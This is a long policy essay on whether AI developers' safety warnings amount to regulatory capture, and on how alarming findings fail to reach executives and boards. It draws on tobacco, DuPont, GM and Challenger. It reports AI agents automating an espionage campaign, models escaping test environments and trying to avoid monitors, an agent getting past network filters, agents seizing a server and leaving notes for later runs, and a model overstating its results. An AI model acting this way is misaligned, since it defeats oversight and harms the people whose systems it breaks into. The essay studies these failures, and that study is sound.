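In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. A day later, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

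Clark called the attack "perplexing". A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue under $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, as had 99 of the 100 senators, but Amodei said he would prefer one national standard.

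The exemption is a good answer to the charge about startups, though Amodei slightly overstated it. SB 53 still requires smaller companies to report critical safety incidents if they train models with enough computing power to count as frontier models, but few startups can afford that much computing power.

Another fact against Sacks's theory is that Anthropic was the only major developer to back SB 53, as *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports. If the law had protected large companies from small ones, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have wanted it too. A narrower version of the charge is more plausible, because SB 53 made developers publish their safety procedures, which Anthropic already did. The law therefore required little new work from Anthropic while forcing large competitors to catch up.

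The people who took sides had their own interests. Reid Hoffman, an investor who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", said his firm had invested in it. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks, runs a rival developer. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, objected that safety groups were using one state to make law for the whole country, a concern that exempting startups doesn't address.

### LeCun and the espionage report

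The dispute resumed a month later over Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company said that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to automate 80% to 90% of a campaign against about 30 organizations. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese state, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The hackers split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks so that Claude would not recognize an attack. A handful of the break-ins succeeded.

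Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun said they were using "dubious studies" to get open models "regulated out of existence" (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*).

LeCun made claims about both Anthropic's evidence and its motive, and several security specialists agreed with him about the evidence. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes them complaining that Anthropic had left out details these reports normally include, such as the internet addresses and file signatures that let other organizations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Anthropic did not name the hacking tools either. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published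 those details in a report on hackers who appeared to use AI, so Anthropic could probably have published more.

The story could still be true despite its poor documentation. Anthropic also admitted that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, which a company exaggerating its product's power might have left out. The 2026 break-ins later confirmed that models can carry out much of an attack without help, but they don't show what happened at those 30 organizations.

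The case for a motive is weaker. The hackers had used a closed model, which runs only on its developer's computers, so the attack is an awkward example for anyone trying to restrict open models. Anthropic could reply that it caught the hackers because it could watch them, whereas nobody monitors a downloaded model. Meta, LeCun's employer, had built its AI reputation on models that people could download, so he had a stake in the argument too. But he has been consistent. When the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's own models in June 2026, he compared the order to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

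LeCun's worry about open models applies whatever Anthropic intends. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. A company can withdraw a closed model within hours, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, so officials would have to be much surer that it was safe before allowing its release. Quartz (2026) reports that Amodei wants the same tests for open and closed models, with exemptions for less capable ones from startups and universities. Even so, the same rule would burden open developers more. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter defending open models, and quotes its reply that it "has never advocated for a ban" on them.

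### The pacing letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow progress. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

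A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories (47%), OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. But the signatories also included senior people at Anthropic's three main competitors, and capture theory can't easily explain why they would ask for rules designed to benefit Anthropic.

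It could explain why they would all want rules that protect the leaders from everyone else. But companies also have an ordinary competitive reason to want a slowdown that applies to all of them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how a developer that slows down alone loses ground to the others, so even one that wants to slow down will keep going until someone can hold all of them to the same limit. The first company to disclose an incident faces a similar problem.

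Politicians quickly cited the letter and the incidents when discussing AI regulation. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, gives both the letter and the break-ins as reasons for mandatory rules. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind the three state laws call the summer's reports a "warning shot". A developer that publishes an incident can therefore expect lawmakers to cite it, whether or not the developer wants new rules.

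### Amodei's essay and OpenAI's call for national rules

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. He acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. He proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside each company, then coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually agreements with other governments, including China's. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a report on how criminals and spies were misusing Claude, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. The timing helped his argument, though Anthropic also publishes such reports at other times.

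OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9. Reuters had recently reported that OpenAI officials kept the episode on the German wiki secret while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. After Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed a federal framework with consistent requirements and promised to admit outside evaluators too (The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*).

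In the worked example, Anthropic's support for SB 53 in 2025 belongs in the upper rows, since the White House was hostile and Congress had come close to blocking state laws. OpenAI's call belongs in the lower rows because, by September 2026, three states had passed laws, Congress was investigating the company, and it was clear that more rules might follow. OpenAI may well have believed in its proposal, but it had good reason to make it either way.

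A national law can also free a company from state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal rules that would override them. Only the text of a bill will show whether a developer that asks for one national standard wants a strong one or wants to replace three state laws with something weaker.

### Objections to pacing

Two opponents of the proposal argued that companies can restrain themselves. Sacks told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, was to agree not to build it, and that demanding a preferred set of rules first would look like "blackmail". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. A company can delay a single product launch on its own, but the employees' letter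 was about the pressure that rivals put on a company that stops.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, focused on Amodei's request for exemptions from competition law, which would let developers agree on limits. Gomez called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Competition law exists because companies that agree to produce less usually do so to raise prices, and a joint slowdown could raise prices even if everyone involved were sincere. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that expensive rules would stifle newcomers. Altman seems to have considered the exemption less important, since he said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

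In an August post, Amodei said that Anthropic tried to make proposals that slowed the leading companies and favored smaller ones. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks replied that a regulator would leave models waiting for approval while China went ahead. Kahn compares AI to San Francisco's restaurants, where big chains cope with food safety rules more easily than family businesses do. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and its diners are better off with the rules. The comparison shows that a rule can favor large firms and still be worth having. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so AI has much less competition to lose.

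President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". The White House Accord that developers signed later that month carries no penalties, so if Anthropic had been trying to capture the federal government, it had achieved little by then.

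Dave Karpf, a professor who studies the politics of technology, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares. He adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank examiners are effective because the government can punish banks, while the evaluators Amodei proposes would have no such power behind them. This objection would apply even if Amodei's motives were perfect. In November, Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for legislation and steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

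### Hiding the evidence

In December 1953 the heads of the main US tobacco companies met to plan their response to research linking smoking to cancer. A few weeks later they promised in more than 400 newspapers to support research and cooperate with public health officials. Meanwhile Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, was learning about nicotine from its parent company's private research, and its chief lawyer wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive.

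In 1963, while the US surgeon general's committee was preparing its first report on smoking, the tobacco company Brown & Williamson and its parent discussed sharing their nicotine research with the committee and decided against it. The committee's 1964 report described smoking as a habit and not an addiction, and the surgeon general did not call nicotine addictive until 1988. Nobody knows how much sooner that would have happened if the committee had seen the research, but the companies withheld evidence on whether nicotine was addictive while the committee was trying to answer that question. The public learned of the decision from documents that a law firm's former employee copied and leaked in the 1990s.

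DuPont hid evidence that a law required it to disclose. The company used PFOA, one of the long-lasting compounds known as PFAS, to make Teflon. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported that PFOA caused birth defects in rats. DuPont then found eye defects in two of seven babies born to women from its Teflon division. By 1984 it also knew that PFOA had reached the tap water of nearby communities, but it published neither finding.

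Since 1977, US law has required chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promptly about evidence of substantial risk. The agency learned what DuPont knew about PFOA only in 2001, after Rob Bilott, a lawyer for a West Virginia farmer whose cows were dying, sent officials key files he had obtained from the company. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million without admitting liability. According to Nathaniel Rich's 2016 account in *The New York Times Magazine*, that was less than 2% of one year's profit from products made with PFOA. In 2017 DuPont and its spin-off Chemours paid $671 million to settle about 3,550 lawsuits. That was still less than a year's profit from those products, which DuPont had been able to sell for two decades after the first warnings about birth defects.

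Both companies relied on the harm taking years to appear and having many possible causes. The victim of a break-in by an AI agent, by contrast, may notice it within days and can sometimes trace it. AI's effects on jobs, mental health or the news media look more like tobacco's, because they build up slowly and the company has usage records that outsiders don't.

Developers also publish relatively little about such harms. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that only 4% of generative AI papers from five leading companies dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance, compared with 6% of those from six US universities. They argue that companies have commercial reasons to play down harms from products already on sale. But the universities' share was similarly low, so commercial motives can't explain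 most of the shortage. Academics might, however, study these harms more if companies gave them the data.

### OpenAI's economic research

In 2023 OpenAI researchers helped write a widely cited paper estimating that AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that the company had since become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left in recent months. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as an advocacy arm for OpenAI.

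Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that as the leading builder of AI it had to find solutions as well as publish research on problems. A spokesman told *Wired* that OpenAI had hired its first chief economist and expanded the team's work, which included studying where AI might cause disruption.

Most of *Wired*'s sources were anonymous, and a company can turn down a paper because it is weak. Kwon's memo is more revealing than the denials because it gives a reason other than quality for holding back a finding. A researcher who discovers that AI is eliminating jobs may have no solution to offer. If OpenAI waits for one before publishing, lawmakers will debate the problem without the evidence, much as the surgeon general's committee did.

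OpenAI had a stake in that debate. Findings about lost jobs could lead to taxes on AI or limits on its use, and they would hurt the company's standing with voters more than its sales pitch to employers.

### Political spending

Companies that want to avoid rules can also spend money on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that began with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta also created political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

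A company can spend money against a law without hiding a risk. Opponents of state laws argue openly that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China, and voters can judge that argument. The spending is more troubling when the company has evidence about the danger that lawmakers haven't seen. Voters in Bores's district could find out who paid for the advertisements, but they had no way to know what OpenAI's economists had found.

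### Testing a company's motives

Companies rarely admit to a strategy, so outsiders have to infer it from the company's behavior. They can look at whether a developer publishes findings that hurt only itself, whether it supports rules that would restrain it, and whether it tells officials in private what it tells the public.

A company seeking rules for the whole industry can make its case more easily with a finding about the industry than with one about its own carelessness. Anthropic's false police tip and its 20 visa applications embarrassed only Anthropic, and it reported both to the affected agencies. The espionage report is weaker evidence of candor because it supported Anthropic's case for regulation, even though it also made Claude look dangerous. OpenAI's six September cases hurt mainly OpenAI, but the company published them after outsiders had exposed the wiki episode.

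Anthropic's support for SB 53 is only modest evidence of sincerity, because the company already did what the law requires. A government power to block a model's release would be a real restraint, and Anthropic had reason to fear it because in June 2026 the government forced the company to suspend its newest models for weeks. In the same month, Amodei asked for the government to have that power, but wanted it limited to four kinds of risk, with protections against political favoritism. Either a sincere reformer or a company that officials had recently treated badly would want those limits.

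In an earlier essay, Amodei argued for starting with transparency laws and adding stricter ones as evidence of danger grew. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that he expected extremely powerful AI within a year or two, while California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass even a light law. A company using fear to capture regulators would probably have asked for stricter laws from the start. The criticism also suggests that Anthropic had a commercial reason to ask for less, since it would have to obey any rules it asked for.

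Private lobbying is the hardest to check. In June 2023 *TIME* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep its general-purpose models out of the "high-risk" category of the AI Act. By the time the documents came out, Altman was publicly urging the US Senate to license powerful models. The positions can be reconciled, because the models of 2022 were much weaker than those he wanted to license. But in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership.

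Anthropic published its letters on California's SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. One of them asked legislators to drop penalties for unsafe practices that hadn't yet caused harm. Anthropic resisted some of the bill's restraints, but it did so openly, which is to its credit on this test. Outsiders don't know what either company says in meetings that leave no public record.

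### Why motive does not settle the question

Suspicion about a developer's motives is a reason to give its warnings less weight, but it is not evidence that the danger is imaginary. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a danger is real, and a developer would warn about it whether it was real or not, because new rules would help its business. The official learns nothing from the warning, and the estimate should stay at 30%. If the developer is twice as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it is not, the estimate should rise to about 46%.

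The objectors' interests deserve the same scrutiny. Jensen Huang has said that AI companies exaggerate dangers to sell security products, but his own company, Nvidia, sells chips that developers would need fewer of in a slowdown. Gomez's company, Cohere, competes with the companies he accuses of forming a cartel. Their arguments may still be right, and officials can judge them by looking at prices, market shares and the cost of compliance.

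DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. It opposed limits on them for years, but in 1986 it supported an international agreement. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont expected to profit because the limits would create a market for more expensive substitutes that it was well placed to make. At the time, DuPont still hadn't told the EPA what it had found in babies born to its Teflon workers. Neither decision changed how dangerous the chemicals were. The threat to the ozone layer was real, and the case for banning CFCs rested on measurements by British scientists in Antarctica, who had no financial interest in the substitutes.

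## How alarming findings reach, or fail to reach, leaders and boards

Executives can hide or publicize a danger only if they know about it. At DuPont and Brown & Williamson, the people with the power to make that decision already knew. At an AI developer, an automated monitor or a tester usually finds the danger first. The news may then have to pass through a team lead, the safety staff and the executives before it reaches the board of directors.

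A finding can get lost at any of these four handoffs. If 80% of serious findings get through each one, only about 41% reach the board. People also shorten what they pass on, and tend to cut the doubts and details first.

### Sorting tens of thousands of cases

In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The cases included models escaping test environments, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitors. Mills's anonymous sources said that testers had provoked some of the behavior on purpose, that some attempts had failed, and that most cases were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

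The total is less surprising given how much testing the companies do, which Mills's sources put at hundreds of thousands of runs or more. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test it could pass only by escaping. At that rate, half a million runs would produce 7,500 cases. The total is a poor measure of how dangerous the models are, but it shows how much sorting somebody has to do before an executive hears about any of the cases.

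Suppose a company has 30,000 cases, of which 30 are serious. Spending 20 minutes on every case would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work, so the company will probably have software score the cases for severity and pass on only those with high scores. The table compares a broad filter, which passes on 90% of serious cases and 2% of minor ones, with a strict filter, which passes on 60% and 0.2%.

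| Filter | Serious cases passed on | Serious cases missed | Minor cases passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 27 | 3 | 599 |
| Strict | 18 | 12 | 60 |

Safety staff using the broad filter would open about 22 minor files for every serious one. They would be tempted to switch to the strict filter, which returns a much higher share of serious files but drops 12 serious cases before staff can see them. Scores based on the harm done also rank a warning sign below an accident, even when the warning sign comes first.

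The backlog also slows disclosure. Altman said OpenAI was trying to balance transparency with understanding "petabytes of agent activity logs", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. The need to understand those logs plausibly explains late public reports, but not late warnings to victims.

Better monitoring doesn't guarantee that people act on what it finds. On September 20, 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutoff then failed, and engineers didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours.

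### When warnings look normal

A team lead who hears about strange model behavior has to decide whether it is strange enough to report. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used documents and interviews to study how NASA made that decision about the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas damaged a seal on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage and concluded that the seals still had a safety margin, and NASA kept flying. When later flights came back with more damage, engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

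On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger*'s last flight in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged them, and a Thiokol executive told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol reversed its advice. The NASA managers who had heard the argument did not tell the officials who made the final launch decision about the engineers' objections, and the shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board.

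Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to a schedule. She also concluded that less information reached each higher level of the organization's formal reviews. Her study covers one agency, and some of the Thiokol engineers blamed management pressure more than she did. Still, her account explains how people can report the warning signs of a disaster up the chain in pieces that each look acceptable.

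OpenAI had a warning of this kind two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. On June 27, 2026, a security tool detected an agent scanning the company's research network for ways in. OpenAI says its responders traced the scan to a hacking test, in which agents were using an internal software server both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

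When the server failed in early July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI reported the flaw to the server software's maker on July 6 and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. OpenAI says its incident leaders did not know about a message board that their own responders had found on June 27.

The on-call staff may have thought that agents in a hacking test were supposed to hack. That would be a reasonable interpretation of a single alert, but a dangerous one once agents were sharing passwords and leaving messages for later runs. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI has conceded it could have reacted sooner.

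The software flaw reached the right person quickly because security teams have a standard procedure for reporting flaws, but agents cooperating against the rules did not fit that procedure. The same thing seems to have happened with the Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI's late email to the government was about a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament.

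Kwon, the company's strategy chief, later told an Australian inquiry that the company had treated the break-in as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*. A security engineer would report a bug through a bug inbox, but an executive told that the company's agent had broken into a foreign government's health system would more likely have called officials.

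The Australian government had a similar problem. Its staff did not open the email for almost 36 hours and then spent days confirming the flaw. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors (GM) delayed a recall for about a decade because it had labeled a dangerous defect as a minor problem. A weak ignition switch could slip out of position on the road, which turned off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars over the defect in 2014, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate for its board, and he reported in May 2014.

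Valukas found that GM engineers knew by 2005 that a driver's knee could knock the key and stall the car. They classified this as a customer convenience problem because the driver could still steer and brake, and they did not realize that the airbags would fail too. A fix therefore had to justify its cost like any other improvement, and the engineers closed the matter after deciding that no solution offered an "acceptable business case". In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper linked the ignition switch to the failed airbags in a fatal crash. GM had a copy of his report, but its own investigators took years to make the same connection.

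The issue went through many committees at GM, but none took charge of it. Employees described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan that nobody carries out. Some took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers had forbidden it, although Valukas could not find a lawyer who had said so. GM's lawyers were settling lawsuits over the crashes, but they needed the general counsel's approval only for the largest settlements, so he did not see the pattern.

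According to Valukas, the chief executive and the board did not learn of the defect until the winter of 2013–14. Senator Richard Blumenthal called the report "the best report money can buy", and Valukas's law firm had worked for GM before. In 2015 GM paid $900 million to settle a criminal case and admitted that it had failed to tell regulators about the defect from the spring of 2012 until early 2014. This admission is the strongest reason to doubt that confusion explains the whole delay, because some employees understood the danger by the spring of 2012 and the company then concealed it.

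### Bad news for executives

Once safety staff decide that a finding matters, someone has to tell an executive who may not want to hear it. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested how people pass on bad news. They gave university students a phone message asking another participant to call home about either good or bad news. Students with bad news were less likely to repeat the whole message, and more often told him to call home without saying what kind of news to expect.

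Telling the boss that a launch has to wait is not much like relaying a message to a stranger. A 1987 experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson gives a better idea of why people hesitate. Volunteers gave somebody the results of an intelligence test, and they took longer to report a failure than a success only when the test taker could see them. They seem to have worried more about how they looked delivering the bad news than about the news itself, which is an argument for anonymous reporting.

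In 2000, management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed a theory of why employees across an organization withhold concerns. Managers dislike criticism and often believe that employees are self-interested and that management knows best, so they keep decisions at the top and set up few ways for staff to object. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is risky or useless. Morrison and Milliken offered no new data, but in 2003 they and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 85% recalled at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise with a boss, most often for fear of getting a bad reputation. The sample was small and the answers relied on memory, so the figure is only a rough guide to other workplaces.

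Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees say the company added no new protections. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but also that it needs to move faster on security.

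The employees' emails went to people who could have acted on the warning, so OpenAI's account of leaders who did not understand the signs is less complete than it sounds. The warning and OpenAI's account can both be true, since the employees warned about weak monitoring in general, while the incident leaders missed a particular message board.

Employees also told *The New York Times* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security. A president has to care about release dates, so he must weigh a security concern against the launch it would delay. Thiokol's head of engineering faced the same conflict when his superior asked him to think like a manager. But a president can also stop a test immediately, while a separate safety department may only be able to advise.

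Staff also watch what happens to colleagues who speak up. In 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers over contacts with an outsider. *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, in The Wall Street Journal, reports that the researchers say they had raised concerns internally, while the company says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Whichever account is right, the firings will probably lead some employees to keep their worries to themselves.

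### What OpenAI's board knew in 2023

The last step, when executives report to the board, is the hardest for anyone else to check. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman in November 2023, explained the decision in a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it nearly impossible for the board to know how well those processes worked.

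Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the model's public release without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey wrote in a book excerpt, published by the newspaper in March 2025, that nobody told OpenAI's independent directors about the test. They found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

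OpenAI rejects much of this criticism. Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, pointed out that ChatGPT began as a research project and used a model that had been available for more than eight months. They also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The review found that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

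The review addresses whether Altman deserved dismissal better than it addresses Toner's complaint. A board can lose trust in a chief executive because it can't check what he says about safety. OpenAI published a summary of the review's findings but not the full report, so outsiders can't see what the lawyers concluded about the safety processes she mentioned. The ChatGPT example is weaker than the others, because a low-key release of an existing model did not look like a matter for the board at the time.

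A finding can reach the board without being disclosed outside the company. In early 2023 a hacker copied messages from an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. OpenAI's leaders told the staff and the board that April, according to two people familiar with the matter. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual.

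Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, sent directors a memo criticizing the company's security. He says the company reprimanded him for it and cited it when firing him in 2024. OpenAI says his concerns did not lead to his departure. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who say staff took security concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

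### Safety committees and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee of its board in May 2024, with Altman as a member until that September. The committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can delay a release until the company resolves a safety concern. Below it, a group of safety staff assesses dangerous abilities and makes recommendations to executives, whose decisions the board can reverse.

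This structure gives independent directors real power over product launches. But OpenAI designed it around those launches, and executives brief the committee on the tests for each major model. The model that did most of the hacking in July 2026 was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a committee that waits for a launch would have had no natural occasion to ask about it.

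Anthropic took a different approach in 2023 with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Directors who don't owe their seats to investors may be more willing to ask about bad news, but they still depend on the company's staff for answers. The trust is also vulnerable because a large enough majority of shareholders can change its rules without the trustees' consent.

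Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy added a way for employees to anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of it, who was to keep the board informed about serious cases. Complaints about the officer would go to directors instead. That month Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so employees would be reporting breaches to one of the people responsible for building the models.

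Anthropic also published some of its own breaches, including a set of tests it finished three days late. This is mild evidence that the process works, since a company that wanted to look perfect would have said nothing. But admitting to a three-day delay is easy, and outsiders can't tell from it how the company would handle a breach that threatened a launch.

### Channels that bypass the boss

California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with a director who is accused of wrongdoing in it.

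A second route can deliver some of the findings lost on the first. In the example of the four handoffs, 41% of serious findings reach the board. If an anonymous channel independently brought it 30% of them, about 59% would reach it by at least one route. The experiment by Bond and Anderson also suggests that people will say more when nobody is watching them.

The law has three gaps that would have mattered in 2026. First, it protects reports from employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out a researcher on another team who notices something odd. Second, the reports must concern a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. An employee who saw agents leaving each other notes in May might reasonably have thought this didn't qualify. Third, a quarterly report can cover events up to three months old, so directors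 might not have read about the notes until late August.

Anonymity is also weak in a small team. If four people knew about a failed test, the manager can probably guess who reported it.

### The directors' duty to ask

Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, gives directors a legal reason to want to hear bad news. The Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 case about a health-care company, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious legal risks to their attention, and not to knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders can sue directors personally for either failure.

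In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sue its directors after a listeria outbreak killed three people. Managers had known about contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. In 2021 Boeing's directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, paid by insurers, in a similar suit over two 737 Max crashes. An AI developer's board would be in a comparable position if it had no way of hearing about break-ins by the company's agents, because controlling its models is as central to the company's business as food safety was to Blue Bell's.

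In 2015 a Delaware judge dismissed a shareholder suit against GM's directors over the company's defective ignition switch because the board had a system for reporting risks, and the shareholders could complain only that it should have been better. Even a bad system is therefore usually enough to protect directors who act in good faith. A director who reads a warning and does nothing is also in more legal danger than one who never receives it, so boards have little reason to ask for more than the minimum reporting.

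A 2023 ruling involving McDonald's partly corrects this by extending the duty of oversight to executives. An executive who deliberately keeps a serious warning from the board can now be personally liable, though shareholders must prove bad faith.

The doctrine also deals mainly with companies that break the law, since Delaware judges rarely hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. SB 53 makes the doctrine more relevant to AI by penalizing developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks. Any money that directors pay goes to the company, however, so the owner of a hacked server gets nothing from such a suit.

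The independent board committee that the White House Accord calls for will see what the company's internal team and outside auditor choose to send it. It would be much harder to hide alarming findings from an auditor who could choose which test logs to read, including those of unreleased models.

### The federal practices of October 2026

The voluntary practices that the three federal agencies published in October come closest to addressing the handoffs where OpenAI's warnings got lost. According to the National Law Review, the agencies recommend severity scoring, practice drills and channels for incoming reports. They also recommend that investigators have people verify the main facts, cross-check them with AI models from a different family, and look for similar behavior in other agents.

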